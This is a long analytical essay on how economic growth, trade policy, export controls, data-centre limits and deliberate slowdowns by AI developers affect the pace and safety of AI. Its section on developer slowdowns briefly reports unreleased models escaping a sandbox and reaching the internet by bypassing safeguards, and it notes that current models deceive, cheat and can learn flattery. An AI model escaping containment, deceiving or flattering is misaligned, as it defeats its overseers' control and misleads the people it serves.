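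| Cause | Total growth | Pace of AI | Safety research's share | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Up at first, lower later (argued) | Slightly faster (argued) | Falls (guessed) | Rises, by definition |
| Broad tariffs | Slightly lower (argued) | Hardly changes if chips are exempt (argued) | No clear change (guessed) | Rises (argued) |
| Chip export controls | Hardly changes (argued) | Slower in China, about the same in the US (argued) | No clear change (guessed) | Could rise or fall (argued) |
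| Limits on skilled immigration | Slightly lower (argued) | Slightly slower in the US (argued) | Depends on the rule (argued) | Rises if researchers join rivals (guessed) |
| Limits on data centres | Lower (argued) | Slower by weeks (argued) | No clear change (guessed) | US lead shrinks (argued) |
| Deliberate slowing of AI | No visible change so far (measured) | Six weeks' delay in one company's next model (measured) | Rises (measured) | Depends on whether rivals slow too (argued) |

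The only measured answers are in the last row, and two of those three rely on what the companies say about themselves.

### Arms races and peace

In 2013, Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China that slows the economy but speeds up research with military uses. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025 after eleven consecutive years of increases, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). That was 2.5% of world output, up from 2.4% a year earlier.

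Rearmament can raise output at first by employing idle workers and factories, as it did in Germany in the 1930s. Over longer periods it slows growth if it replaces investment. For example, if investment returns 10% a year and world military spending doubles from 2.5% to 5% of output, with all the extra money taken from investment, annual growth falls by about 0.25 percentage points. If the money comes from consumption instead, growth need not fall.

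The boost to AI would probably be smaller than Kawoomba expected. In the mid-1960s, the US government paid for about two thirds of the country's research and development, and the Pentagon's research agency supported much of the early work on AI. Today, companies pay for most research and development. If governments put a tenth of the world's military spending into AI, they would add about $290 billion a year, roughly a third of what the five largest corporate spenders planned for 2026. The formula used earlier for budget cuts, run in reverse, implies that any given amount of training compute would arrive about ten weeks sooner. Scarce chips would reduce the gain, though governments can also help in ways that cost little, such as making it easier to build new power stations.

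The greater danger is in how people would use the technology. A state that fears defeat has a reason to deploy a system before testing it properly, and secrecy would keep outside researchers from examining it. A military project might be better protected against theft, but there is little reason to expect it to spend more of its effort on keeping AI under human control.

Luke_A_Somers, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, thought that high growth with total peace would be much better than low growth with war. He expected companies to be satisfied with "tool AI", which carries out tasks without goals of its own, more often than a nation at war would be. That reason is weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and act for hours. His conclusion may still be right, because a company can lose a market without fearing invasion.

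Peace could therefore make AI safer and also raise growth. US military spending fell from about 6% of output in the mid-1980s to about 3% in the late 1990s, and the economy grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000. Most of that boom had other causes, including computers and the internet. By the calculation above, moving 1% of output from weapons to investment would add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth. The money and engineers freed from military work could also speed up AI slightly, so the case for peace depends on the benefits of calmer politics outweighing the harm from faster AI progress.

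Another commenter asked how working to cut US military spending would rank as a goal for people who want to do the most good. A smaller US budget does not by itself mean peace. US spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, but spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%, with increases of 7.4% in China and 14% in Europe (SIPRI, 2026). Mutual reductions would reduce rivalry, while a cut by one side might only lead its allies to rearm.

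### Tariffs and chip export controls

A tariff makes people buy less of an imported product or replace it with something more expensive. The yearly loss, as a share of output, is roughly

loss = ½ × *m* × *e* × *τ*²

where *m* is imports as a share of output, *e* is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and *τ* is the tariff. US imports of goods are about 11% of output. With *e* at 2 and a tariff of 15% on everything, the loss is about 0.25% of output. This is a one-off fall in the level of output. Spread over five years, it lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. Retaliation and uncertainty about future tariffs can make the damage several times larger, but it would still be small compared with the gap between 4% and 1% growth.

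AI developers have avoided part of even this cost. In April 2025, the US government exempted computers and chips from its broadest tariffs. Without an exemption, a 25% tariff on equipment that makes up 60% of the cost of a data centre would raise the total by 15% and delay AI by about a month. A trade war with such an exemption is close to the worst kind of slowdown for someone who wants slower growth to gain time, because it slows the rest of the economy, barely affects AI and makes governments trust one another less.

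Chip export controls do nearly the opposite, because they target AI and barely affect total growth. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. While chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy usually goes to someone else, so the controls mainly change who has computing power and leave the world's total about the same.

Anthropic credits US and allied innovation, together with export controls, for democracies' large lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* describes three ways around the controls: chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It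 thinks the US could have a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government closed these loopholes. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in tighter rules as well as a safety argument for them.

A shortage of chips also encourages developers to use them more efficiently. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese developers have made up for theirs with better algorithms and engineering. Those methods could remain in use after export controls end, and developers elsewhere can adopt any that become public.

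Export controls could make rivalry more or less dangerous. If they give one country a long lead, it can delay a risky AI system without falling behind, as in Currie's second model of an AI race, where a team with a large enough lead can choose more safety and still win. But a country that cannot buy chips may see the restrictions as an attempt to hold it back and put more money into its own chip industry. In 2025, China responded to American trade measures by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

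### Limits on skilled immigration

Limits on immigration keep out people who could work on either capabilities or safety. In the United States, about two fifths of scientists and engineers with doctorates were born abroad, according to the National Science Foundation.

Ending the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, would have a modest direct effect on growth. New visas for most employers are capped at 85,000 a year, about 0.05% of the US workforce. If each holder produces twice as much as the average worker, ending these visas would lower US growth by at most a tenth of a percentage point a year. This estimate excludes the benefits to other people from the holders' inventions, which could add a good deal over decades. World growth would fall by less than US growth, because most of those workers would produce something wherever they lived.

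The effect on AI depends on how the loss of researchers is split between capabilities and safety. In the earlier example, the speed of research rose with the number of researchers to the power 0.8 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety. If both fields lose 10% of their researchers, capabilities research slows by 8% and safety research by 4%, so there is about 4% more safety progress for each unit of capability progress. If capabilities research loses 10%, this ratio falls below its original level only when safety research loses more than 19%.

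Safety research could easily lose more than its share of researchers under some immigration rules. A tighter H-1B cap would mainly hurt companies, because universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt. But in September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with most new H-1B petitions for workers who were abroad. That is a tenth of a year's pay for a researcher earning $1 million at a company, but two thirds for one earning $150,000 at a non-profit. Many safety researchers work at the large AI companies, which can afford the fee, but it would fall heavily on the independent groups that check those companies' work.

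Researchers who are refused a US visa will keep working elsewhere. Some will join a US company's office in London or Toronto, which changes very little. Others will stay in China and help a rival developer. The United States would then lose growth and part of its lead without delaying advanced AI by much.

### Power and data centres

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection to the state's main electricity grid and barred further approvals until it was complete. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that new power requests totalled 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects* (2026) puts that total at more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Developers often apply in several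 places before choosing one, so they would probably never have built most of the projects behind these requests.

The order built on a state law of June 2025. The law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and accept cuts in their supply, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm. After Abbott's directive, the grid operator suspended the notices it had planned to send large projects on 7 August. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported that month that nobody knew how long the pause would last.

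The Texas order was narrower than some headlines suggested. Bavto (2026) pointed out in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* that Texas had not banned construction. The order did not automatically affect existing data centres, and projects outside the main grid follow a different process. Applicants had to disclose their electricity and water demand, their public subsidies, their effects on nearby communities and who controlled them. A grid operator or governor can reasonably ask about these things, but they have nothing to do with whether an AI system is safe.

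If such a pause left leading developers with 10% less computing power than planned, and training compute grew fivefold a year, they would reach any given amount about 24 days late. The true delay would probably be shorter, since developers can build elsewhere, generate their own power or outbid other users for existing capacity. The delay would also start late, because a project that loses its place in the queue today might not have opened for two years.

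A nationwide limit would reduce growth much more. AI investment may have contributed half a percentage point or more to US growth in early 2026, so a halt to new data centres could remove about that much for as long as it lasted. Some of the electricians and materials would go to houses and factories instead, and households might pay less for electricity. The limit would also delay AI for longer, though companies could store the chips they couldn't power or ship them to countries with spare electricity. Storing them would create a small hardware overhang. Moving advanced AI abroad might put its models where governments have less oversight and theft is easier.

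Power limits delay advanced AI, but they don't require anyone to use the extra time for safety. When a company is short of computing power, its safety team has to compete with product teams for what remains, and it could lose. Regulators could change this by making a power connection depend on safety tests, but the Texas audit included no such condition.

### When developers slow down on purpose

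OpenAI held back its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026) described this delay in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, along with Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

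Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had argued for such delays in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the safety of that year's models to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

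Amodei, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks extra years are most valuable late in AI's development. By his reasoning, a slump in 2014 that delayed all AI research by two years would have helped little, while a two-year slowdown now could help a great deal.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, and planned to add more than 100 others, including some leaders of capabilities research. Moving staff this way directly increases the share of effort that goes to safety, which none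 of the other causes clearly does.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that extends the wait to between 60 and 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. If a new generation takes four months to develop and depends entirely on the latest model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50% to 75%. These are upper limits, because developers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

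METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double the speed, a company could stop entirely for six weeks, work for the next six, and still make as much progress as it had in twelve weeks a year before. The November delay affected only one stage of training, so it probably slowed Anthropic's progress less than a full stop would have.

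*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could answer part of this objection if the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings.

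So far, these delays have had no visible effect on growth. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter that included both of OpenAI's pauses, and companies kept building data centres. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day it announced its delay, but that is poor evidence that investors liked the decision, because the shares were joining major indexes that day and index funds had to buy them. A slowdown long enough to make companies cancel data centres would lower growth, much as a bust in AI investment would. It would also postpone any growth that advanced AI might bring.

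### Whether rivals would catch up

If a single developer slows down, that may change who builds the most capable model but not when it gets built. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

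An agreement among the companies to hold back products would spread the cost, but it can break competition law. Amodei therefore expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can impose these measures on a developer that refuses.

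ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual objection to national rules, that China would carry on at full speed. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and published ideas, and copy efficiency gains that others have already tested, so they would lose some of this help if American developers slowed.

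The disagreement is about how much the leader's progress speeds up the developers behind it. If the gap is now 6.5 months and US developers work at half speed for a year, they make six months' worth of progress at today's pace.

| Chinese speed during that year | Gap at the end, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | 3.5 |
| Half | 6.5 |

In the first row, the United States loses nearly all of its lead over China and could not safely repeat the slowdown. In the last row, it keeps its whole lead, and both countries gain six months.

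ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power or methods to shrink their lead over Chinese developers but not eliminate it. This is consistent with the estimates of delay from smaller budgets, in which halving a developer's computing power delays it by about five months. That is slightly less than the present gap, so American companies would keep a small lead even if Chinese developers didn't slow at all. The lead could disappear if less computing power also slowed the search for better algorithms. It would be larger if export controls kept Chinese developers short of chips, which is one reason Amodei wants the controls to accompany any slowdown.

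A rule that delayed only the public release of new models would better protect the lead over Chinese developers, who would have less to learn from. But it would not slow capabilities, and companies would keep using the unreleased models internally. It would help against misuse by the public but do little about an AI system that escapes from its developer, as in OpenAI's case.

Even if rivals catch up, a safe transition becomes less likely only if they are less careful or if a closer race makes everyone less careful. Both seem likely enough to take seriously, but they are guesses about future behaviour. They also have to be weighed against the months of safety work the slowdown allows.

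### Poorer countries, ageing and education

Faster growth in the poorest countries would barely raise world growth. Countries the World Bank classes as low-income produce less than 1% of world output, so raising their growth from 4% to 8% would add less than 0.04 percentage points to world growth. The faster growth would greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people but have almost no effect on the pace of AI.

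Douglas_Reay, one of Yudkowsky's commenters, suggested an indirect benefit of growth. Countries tend to have lower birth rates as they become richer, so slow growth could leave the world with more poorly educated people struggling to survive. He thought they might support bad decisions about AI for short-term nationalist reasons. Another commenter considered it extremely unlikely that a poor country would develop advanced AI first. Reay replied that one country's problems can affect others, and that a small, rich country with a strong computer industry might make different decisions about AI if it had a large, poor and well-armed neighbour. This mechanism is possible but speculative, and the case for helping poor countries doesn't depend on it.

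Population ageing slows growth by reducing the number of workers. If a country's workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year instead of staying level, growth is about half a percentage point lower. After five years the economy is 2.5% smaller than it would have been, which delays AI by about six days if AI's share of output stays the same. A shortage of workers also makes automation more profitable. South Korea, Japan and Germany have ageing workforces and are among the countries with the most robots per factory worker. Ageing might therefore not slow AI development, and could even speed it up.

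Christiano hoped for better education and institutions, which would probably raise growth. Schooling works slowly, though. A child who starts school in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2050. Institutions can improve faster, for example when a regulator hires people who understand AI. A few such people could affect the odds of a safe transition without visibly changing growth.

Good research doesn't always require a strong economy, either. When a reader asked what kind of society is best at solving difficult problems, D_Alex suggested that the Soviet Union may have gained the most insight from few material resources. It valued education and put the first person in space despite a badly run economy. But it also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so scientific skill alone doesn't guarantee safety.

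Mitchell_Porter asked whether a world with an anti-intellectual culture would have a better chance at friendly AI, and whether a world where fewer people spread rationalist ideas would. Yudkowsky answered the first question with the same conditional yes he gave to the one about dumber politicians. He answered no to the second, because the few people who spread those ideas were doing most of the work on friendly AI.

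### Growth and safety in all four combinations

Measures that make AI safer can raise growth or lower it. Peace with less military spending would probably raise it a little, while a long pause in frontier training would probably lower it. Dangerous choices can also affect growth in either direction, since a rush to build data centres adds to it and a long arms race eventually reduces it. Each of these judgements depends on an assumption that could be wrong. For example, an arms race might lead to cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and the following year they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

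| | Odds of a safe transition rise | Odds of a safe transition fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth rises** | Lasting peace between the United States and China. The odds would fall instead if the freed money and engineers sped up AI by enough to outweigh the calmer politics. | Faster approval of power and data centres for AI. The odds would rise instead if careful developers gained a longer lead and spent it on safety. |
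| **Growth falls** | A long pause in frontier training, with the time spent on safety. The odds would fall instead if less careful rivals caught up. | A long arms race. The odds would rise instead if a near-disaster led the rivals to agree on limits in time. |

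## Changing what gets faster instead of the overall pace

Differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work, whatever the overall pace. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed the idea under the name "differential technological development". According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

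Bostrom thought that nobody could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could develop it. For something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many states could use it to attack, and he favoured speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered work that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security.

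The case for differential progress, which means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work, doesn't depend on whether faster overall growth helps or hurts. Suppose each 1% rise in the speed of protective work adds 0.3 percentage points to the odds of a safe transition, and each 1% rise in the speed of dangerous work subtracts 0.2. Growth that speeds up both equally then improves the odds, but it would worsen them if the two numbers were swapped. In either case, speeding up only the protective work improves the odds.

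| Change | Odds if growth helps | Odds if growth hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work run 10% faster | Up 1 point | Down 1 point |
| Only protective work runs 10% faster | Up 3 points | Up 2 points |
| Only dangerous work runs 10% slower | Up 2 points | Up 3 points |

People who disagree about the first row can still agree about the other two if they can tell protective work from dangerous work and change the pace of one without changing the pace of the other.

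In 2014, Christiano judged differential intellectual progress to be about ten times as important as overall intellectual progress. He thought uniform progress mainly changes when things happen, and that how quickly people create problems relative to how quickly they solve them matters more. If the ratio is ten, then when everything speeds up together, the harm from faster dangerous work cancels about nine tenths of the good from faster protective work. He was somewhat hesitant about this judgement because so few people outside his circle shared it.

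He preferred work on collective decision-making to work on automation, and guessed that progress in the social sciences improves the balance on average while progress in the hard sciences worsens it. He thought research on where AI is heading was probably more important than research that helps AI get there, even though he expected it to change the world much less. A commenter pointed out that the ratio could be misleading if overall progress were much easier to change. If the ratio is ten and general progress has a positive effect, someone who could speed up general progress twenty times as much for the same money would do more good that way.

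### Reflection and cooperation

Tomasik extended the idea beyond technology to philosophy, social science, tolerance and institutions for cooperation. Developers in an arms race build whatever can win, even if it is much worse than any of them would like. With more time and better institutions, they could agree on a compromise that each side prefers to the likely result of the race. He wanted reflection to spread across society and between countries, because if careful people alone slowed down to think, they would be less likely to influence the outcome.

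Many of his examples have mixed effects. Education spreads wisdom but also speeds up technology. Popular science helps the public prepare for inventions and also attracts people into the fields that produce them. He guessed that popularising mathematics or palaeontology does more good than harm, but he was less sure about computer science.

People may also disagree about what needs protecting. Tomasik gives most weight to reducing suffering, and he expects space colonisation to increase it. He therefore probably opposes disaster shelters, which would help humanity survive and eventually colonise space. If education raises the number of people who favour shelters from ten to 1,000 and the number who oppose them from one to 100, supporters go from outnumbering opponents by nine to outnumbering them by 900. Educating everyone may therefore leave someone with his values worse off. Most people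 who worry about AI want humanity to survive, so this disagreement matters less for a safe transition than for what happens afterwards.

### Whether anyone can steer progress

A commenter debating Christiano thought people know how to speed up progress but not how to steer it. Christiano answered that work on institutions and human decision-making had succeeded before and could do so again. When asked what this would have meant in 1800 or 1900, another participant suggested international cooperation and better legal systems, but admitted that easy, concrete examples are hard to find because people have usually done them already.

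Bostrom's list supports the sceptics. In 2002, he recommended reaching superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks, and he saw a strong initial case for promoting information technology. By 2014, he was arguing that faster computer hardware would probably make AI harder to control. Since the person who proposed steering changed his mind about such a central technology within twelve years, a funder should expect to be wrong about some of the technologies it tries to speed up or slow down.

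*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* presents a model in which nobody knows how risky a technology is until someone invents it. Some inventions are antidotes to others, so the danger depends on the order in which they are discovered. For example, suppose a dangerous technology and its antidote arrive ten years apart, in random order, and the world faces a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe while it has the dangerous technology but not the antidote.

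| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| All progress runs twice as fast | 5% |
| The chance that the antidote comes first rises from 50% to 60% | 7% |

Doubling the pace works better than steering here unless steering can raise that chance to about 74%. But doubling the pace of all human progress is a far larger change than anyone could make, and the advantage disappears if the danger comes all at once when the technology arrives. The assumption of complete ignorance also fits AI poorly, since people described the danger years in advance, though they may still be wrong about which research reduces it.

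### A safety method that sold AI

Protective and dangerous work often share people and tools. A clear example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people hold. In 2017 they showed that this method could teach software to do things that are hard to specify in a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

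The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT later that year, and the chatbot's success helped set off the investment boom in AI.

In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano offered funding for research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. It is hard to say whether his own method qualifies. It made models more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it can also reward flattery, because people like to hear that they are right. Christiano later defended it by arguing that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that a delay would have made capabilities emerge more suddenly. Critics think even a modest acceleration did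 harm by intensifying competition.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that an innovation would be worth having even if it sped up friendly AI twice as much as AI in general, unless friendly AI required it. We can test this using the earlier assumption that safety work grows by 10% a year. Suppose an innovation makes safety research 20% faster and other AI research 10% faster, so advanced AI arrives sooner. If AI was ten years away, safety researchers would get about 3% more done before it arrived. If it was forty years away, they would get 17% less done, because they would lose nearly four years at the end, when their field would have been largest. Innovations like this are therefore easier to justify when advanced AI is close.

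Researchers can also choose problems whose solutions have less commercial value. Wei Dai preferred work on how to give an AI the right goals over work on stable self-improvement, partly because the work on goals would be less useful to anyone building unfriendly AI.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, doubts that this separation can go very far. Responding to a suggestion to speed up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing down language models, he argued that medicine advances through a whole economy of supporting industries. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because hospitals also needed industrial supplies of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health than AlphaFold, and thinks their usefulness is also what makes them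 dangerous. His argument is strongest for general capabilities and weaker for tests for deception or protection against theft, which can make an AI system safer without making it much more capable.

### Where the extra researchers come from

Extra funding for a protective field can raise pay instead of producing more protective work. *Contributing to tech progress* (Christiano 2013) discusses how funding one area raises the price of its inputs and draws researchers away from others. If a foundation raises a field's budget by 10% and no more qualified people are available, pay rises by 10% and the amount of research stays the same. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, pay and staff both rise by about 5%.

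The effect on safety depends on what those researchers would have done otherwise. Hiring someone who would have worked on capabilities adds to safety research and reduces capabilities research, while hiring someone from pandemic prevention weakens another kind of protection. New researchers may also find that the easiest problems have already been solved. But Christiano lists ways funding can attract further effort, such as removing a bottleneck or giving a field more visibility and prestige. These effects may matter more in a small field like AI safety, where one good result can persuade other researchers that progress is possible.

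### Choosing projects without settling the question

Any actual project to raise growth advances some things more than others, so Tomasik expects its effects on technology and wisdom to be more uneven than those of growth in general. People who can't decide whether growth makes the transition safer could therefore favor projects that look good either way. Bostrom gave peace and international cooperation as examples of developments that would be beneficial in almost all scenarios.

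Developing ways for inspectors to confirm that large data centres are idle would be worthwhile whether or not growth makes AI safer. It would cost little and barely affect growth. Rival countries could use these methods to slow dangerous work together if growth turns out to be harmful, or to pause a particular AI project without holding back the rest of the economy if growth turns out to be helpful. Inspectors might miss a secret data centre, but that is a reason to improve the methods in either case.

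Making AI chips cheaper would not make the transition safer. It would raise growth, which is welcome if growth helps, but it would also bring advanced AI closer, let more groups join the race and add to the hardware overhang. Tomasik lists all three effects among Bostrom's reasons for thinking that faster hardware makes AI harder to control. Anyone who thinks safety research mainly needs more time should oppose making chips cheaper.

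People disagree about whether governments should have better forecasting tools. Carl Shulman suggested forecasting tournaments and prediction markets to help major institutions respond to AI, and Christiano's preference for better decision-making supports the same approach. Tomasik worried that these tools would indirectly speed up technology, and that they could accelerate an arms race if only one government had them. Sharing the methods and forecasts internationally would address the arms-race concern.

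The test ignores how large the effects are. A project that improves the odds by 0.1 points whether growth helps or hurts passes the test. A project that improves them by two points if growth helps, but worsens them by 0.1 points if growth hurts, fails it. If both views of growth are equally likely, the second project is much better. The test is most useful to people who don't trust their own probabilities.

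### The cost to people alive now

Even if slower growth made the transition safer, it would make people poorer. If the world economy grew at 2% a year for ten years instead of 3%, annual output would be about 9% lower by the end. The lost output over the decade would total about $64 trillion at today's prices, or nearly $8,000 per person.

Christiano said he found it painful to disagree with supporters of faster progress. He believed society underestimates how much growth improves lives, and that for people living in the next hundred years, perhaps even five hundred, the benefits of progress are the most important consideration. He was as uncomfortable with harming the people around him for the sake of the distant future as with harming them for his own gain.

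If we count only people alive today, the slowdown would have to reduce extinction risk by about two percentage points to justify its cost. A person with 40 years left to live would give up about 3.3 years' worth of consumption if the 9% loss is permanent. Using the earlier figure of four years of consumption for a year of life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 1.6 years of consumption to that person. At the current growth of training compute, a 9% smaller budget delays AI by about three weeks, which is very unlikely to reduce the risk by two points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the slowdown for a much smaller reduction in risk.

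Barnett favours faster AI mainly for its near-term benefits. He expects medical advances and prosperity for billions of people, and he doubts that anyone can predict AI's effects over billions of years. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, and that hardly anyone would accept a devastating war now because of calculations about the next billion years. He also argues that if AI destroyed humanity, it might build a civilisation of its own, in which case the loss would be the eight billion people alive today, not all future intelligent life.

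He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The death toll would probably be lower. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 620 million in ten years. If AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and every death counted equally, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If AI prevented only a tenth of the deaths at first, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

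### Cluelessness

In her 2016 work on *cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about distant consequences. Helping a stranger across the road might change whom they meet and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. This is simple cluelessness, in which a person has no reason to expect either result more than the other and can reasonably ignore both. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them.

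Growth and AI are a case of the complex kind. Serial research favors slower growth, while the danger of wars along the way favors faster growth. We can't assume these effects cancel out just because they are unpredictable. A sure benefit in the present doesn't necessarily settle the choice either. If the long-run effect could reasonably lie anywhere between −100 and +100, adding a sure benefit of 1 moves the range to between −99 and +101, and it's still unclear what to do.

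This weakens Barnett's argument for focusing on present benefits because the long-run future is unpredictable, but it also weakens the case for giving up growth. Someone who can't tell whether slower growth improves the long-run future has no clear justification for making others poorer. Barnett's case also rests on his belief that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone in the short term, such as within twenty years, and that delay would barely change that risk.

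### When a delay is worth most

Bostrom also counted only people alive today, and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his basic model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research lowers that chance. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at rate *r*, the best delay in years is

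*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is not to wait.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
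| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Delay is worthwhile only while safety research removes risk faster than illness and ageing kill people. Bostrom then let the rate of safety progress vary. He expected it to jump once researchers could study the finished system, so the best choice was often to pause for months or a few years at that stage. He summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, slower general growth is a poor way to gain time, because it mostly delays reaching that stage. He also warned that a badly designed pause in AI could cause a recession, which might make people see the world as a struggle over fixed resources.

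In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objected to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic noted that Bostrom's measure of risk could also mean the expected share of people who die, so the 97% figure might describe killing nearly everyone to give the survivors very long lives. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when average life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. In the paper's discussion, he added that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, though it might be one part of a better one. Including future generations would usually justify longer delays, since extinction would then be a far greater loss.

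### Whether to publish an idea that would raise growth

In 2013, Yudkowsky hesitated to publish his ideas for raising growth, even though he thought the chance that anyone would adopt them because of him was tiny. A small chance reduces the expected benefits and harms in the same proportion, so the decision should depend on whether the ideas would do more good than harm if they worked.

A conscientious person who is unsure about the long-run effect of growth can probably still publish most ideas that would raise it. For example, advice that helps central banks avoid recessions has no special connection to AI. It would keep people in work soon after a bank followed it, and would bring advanced AI closer by days or weeks at most if AI's share of the economy stayed the same.

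Yudkowsky's city-wide fleet of self-driving electric cars is a harder case. He thought people could build it with 2013 technology. If so, it would mostly save time and lives on the road. If it needed much better AI, building it would also fund research and chips that other AI developers could use. He would then have a reason to publish the parts about electric cars and road design, but think longer about whether to publish the parts that would speed up AI.
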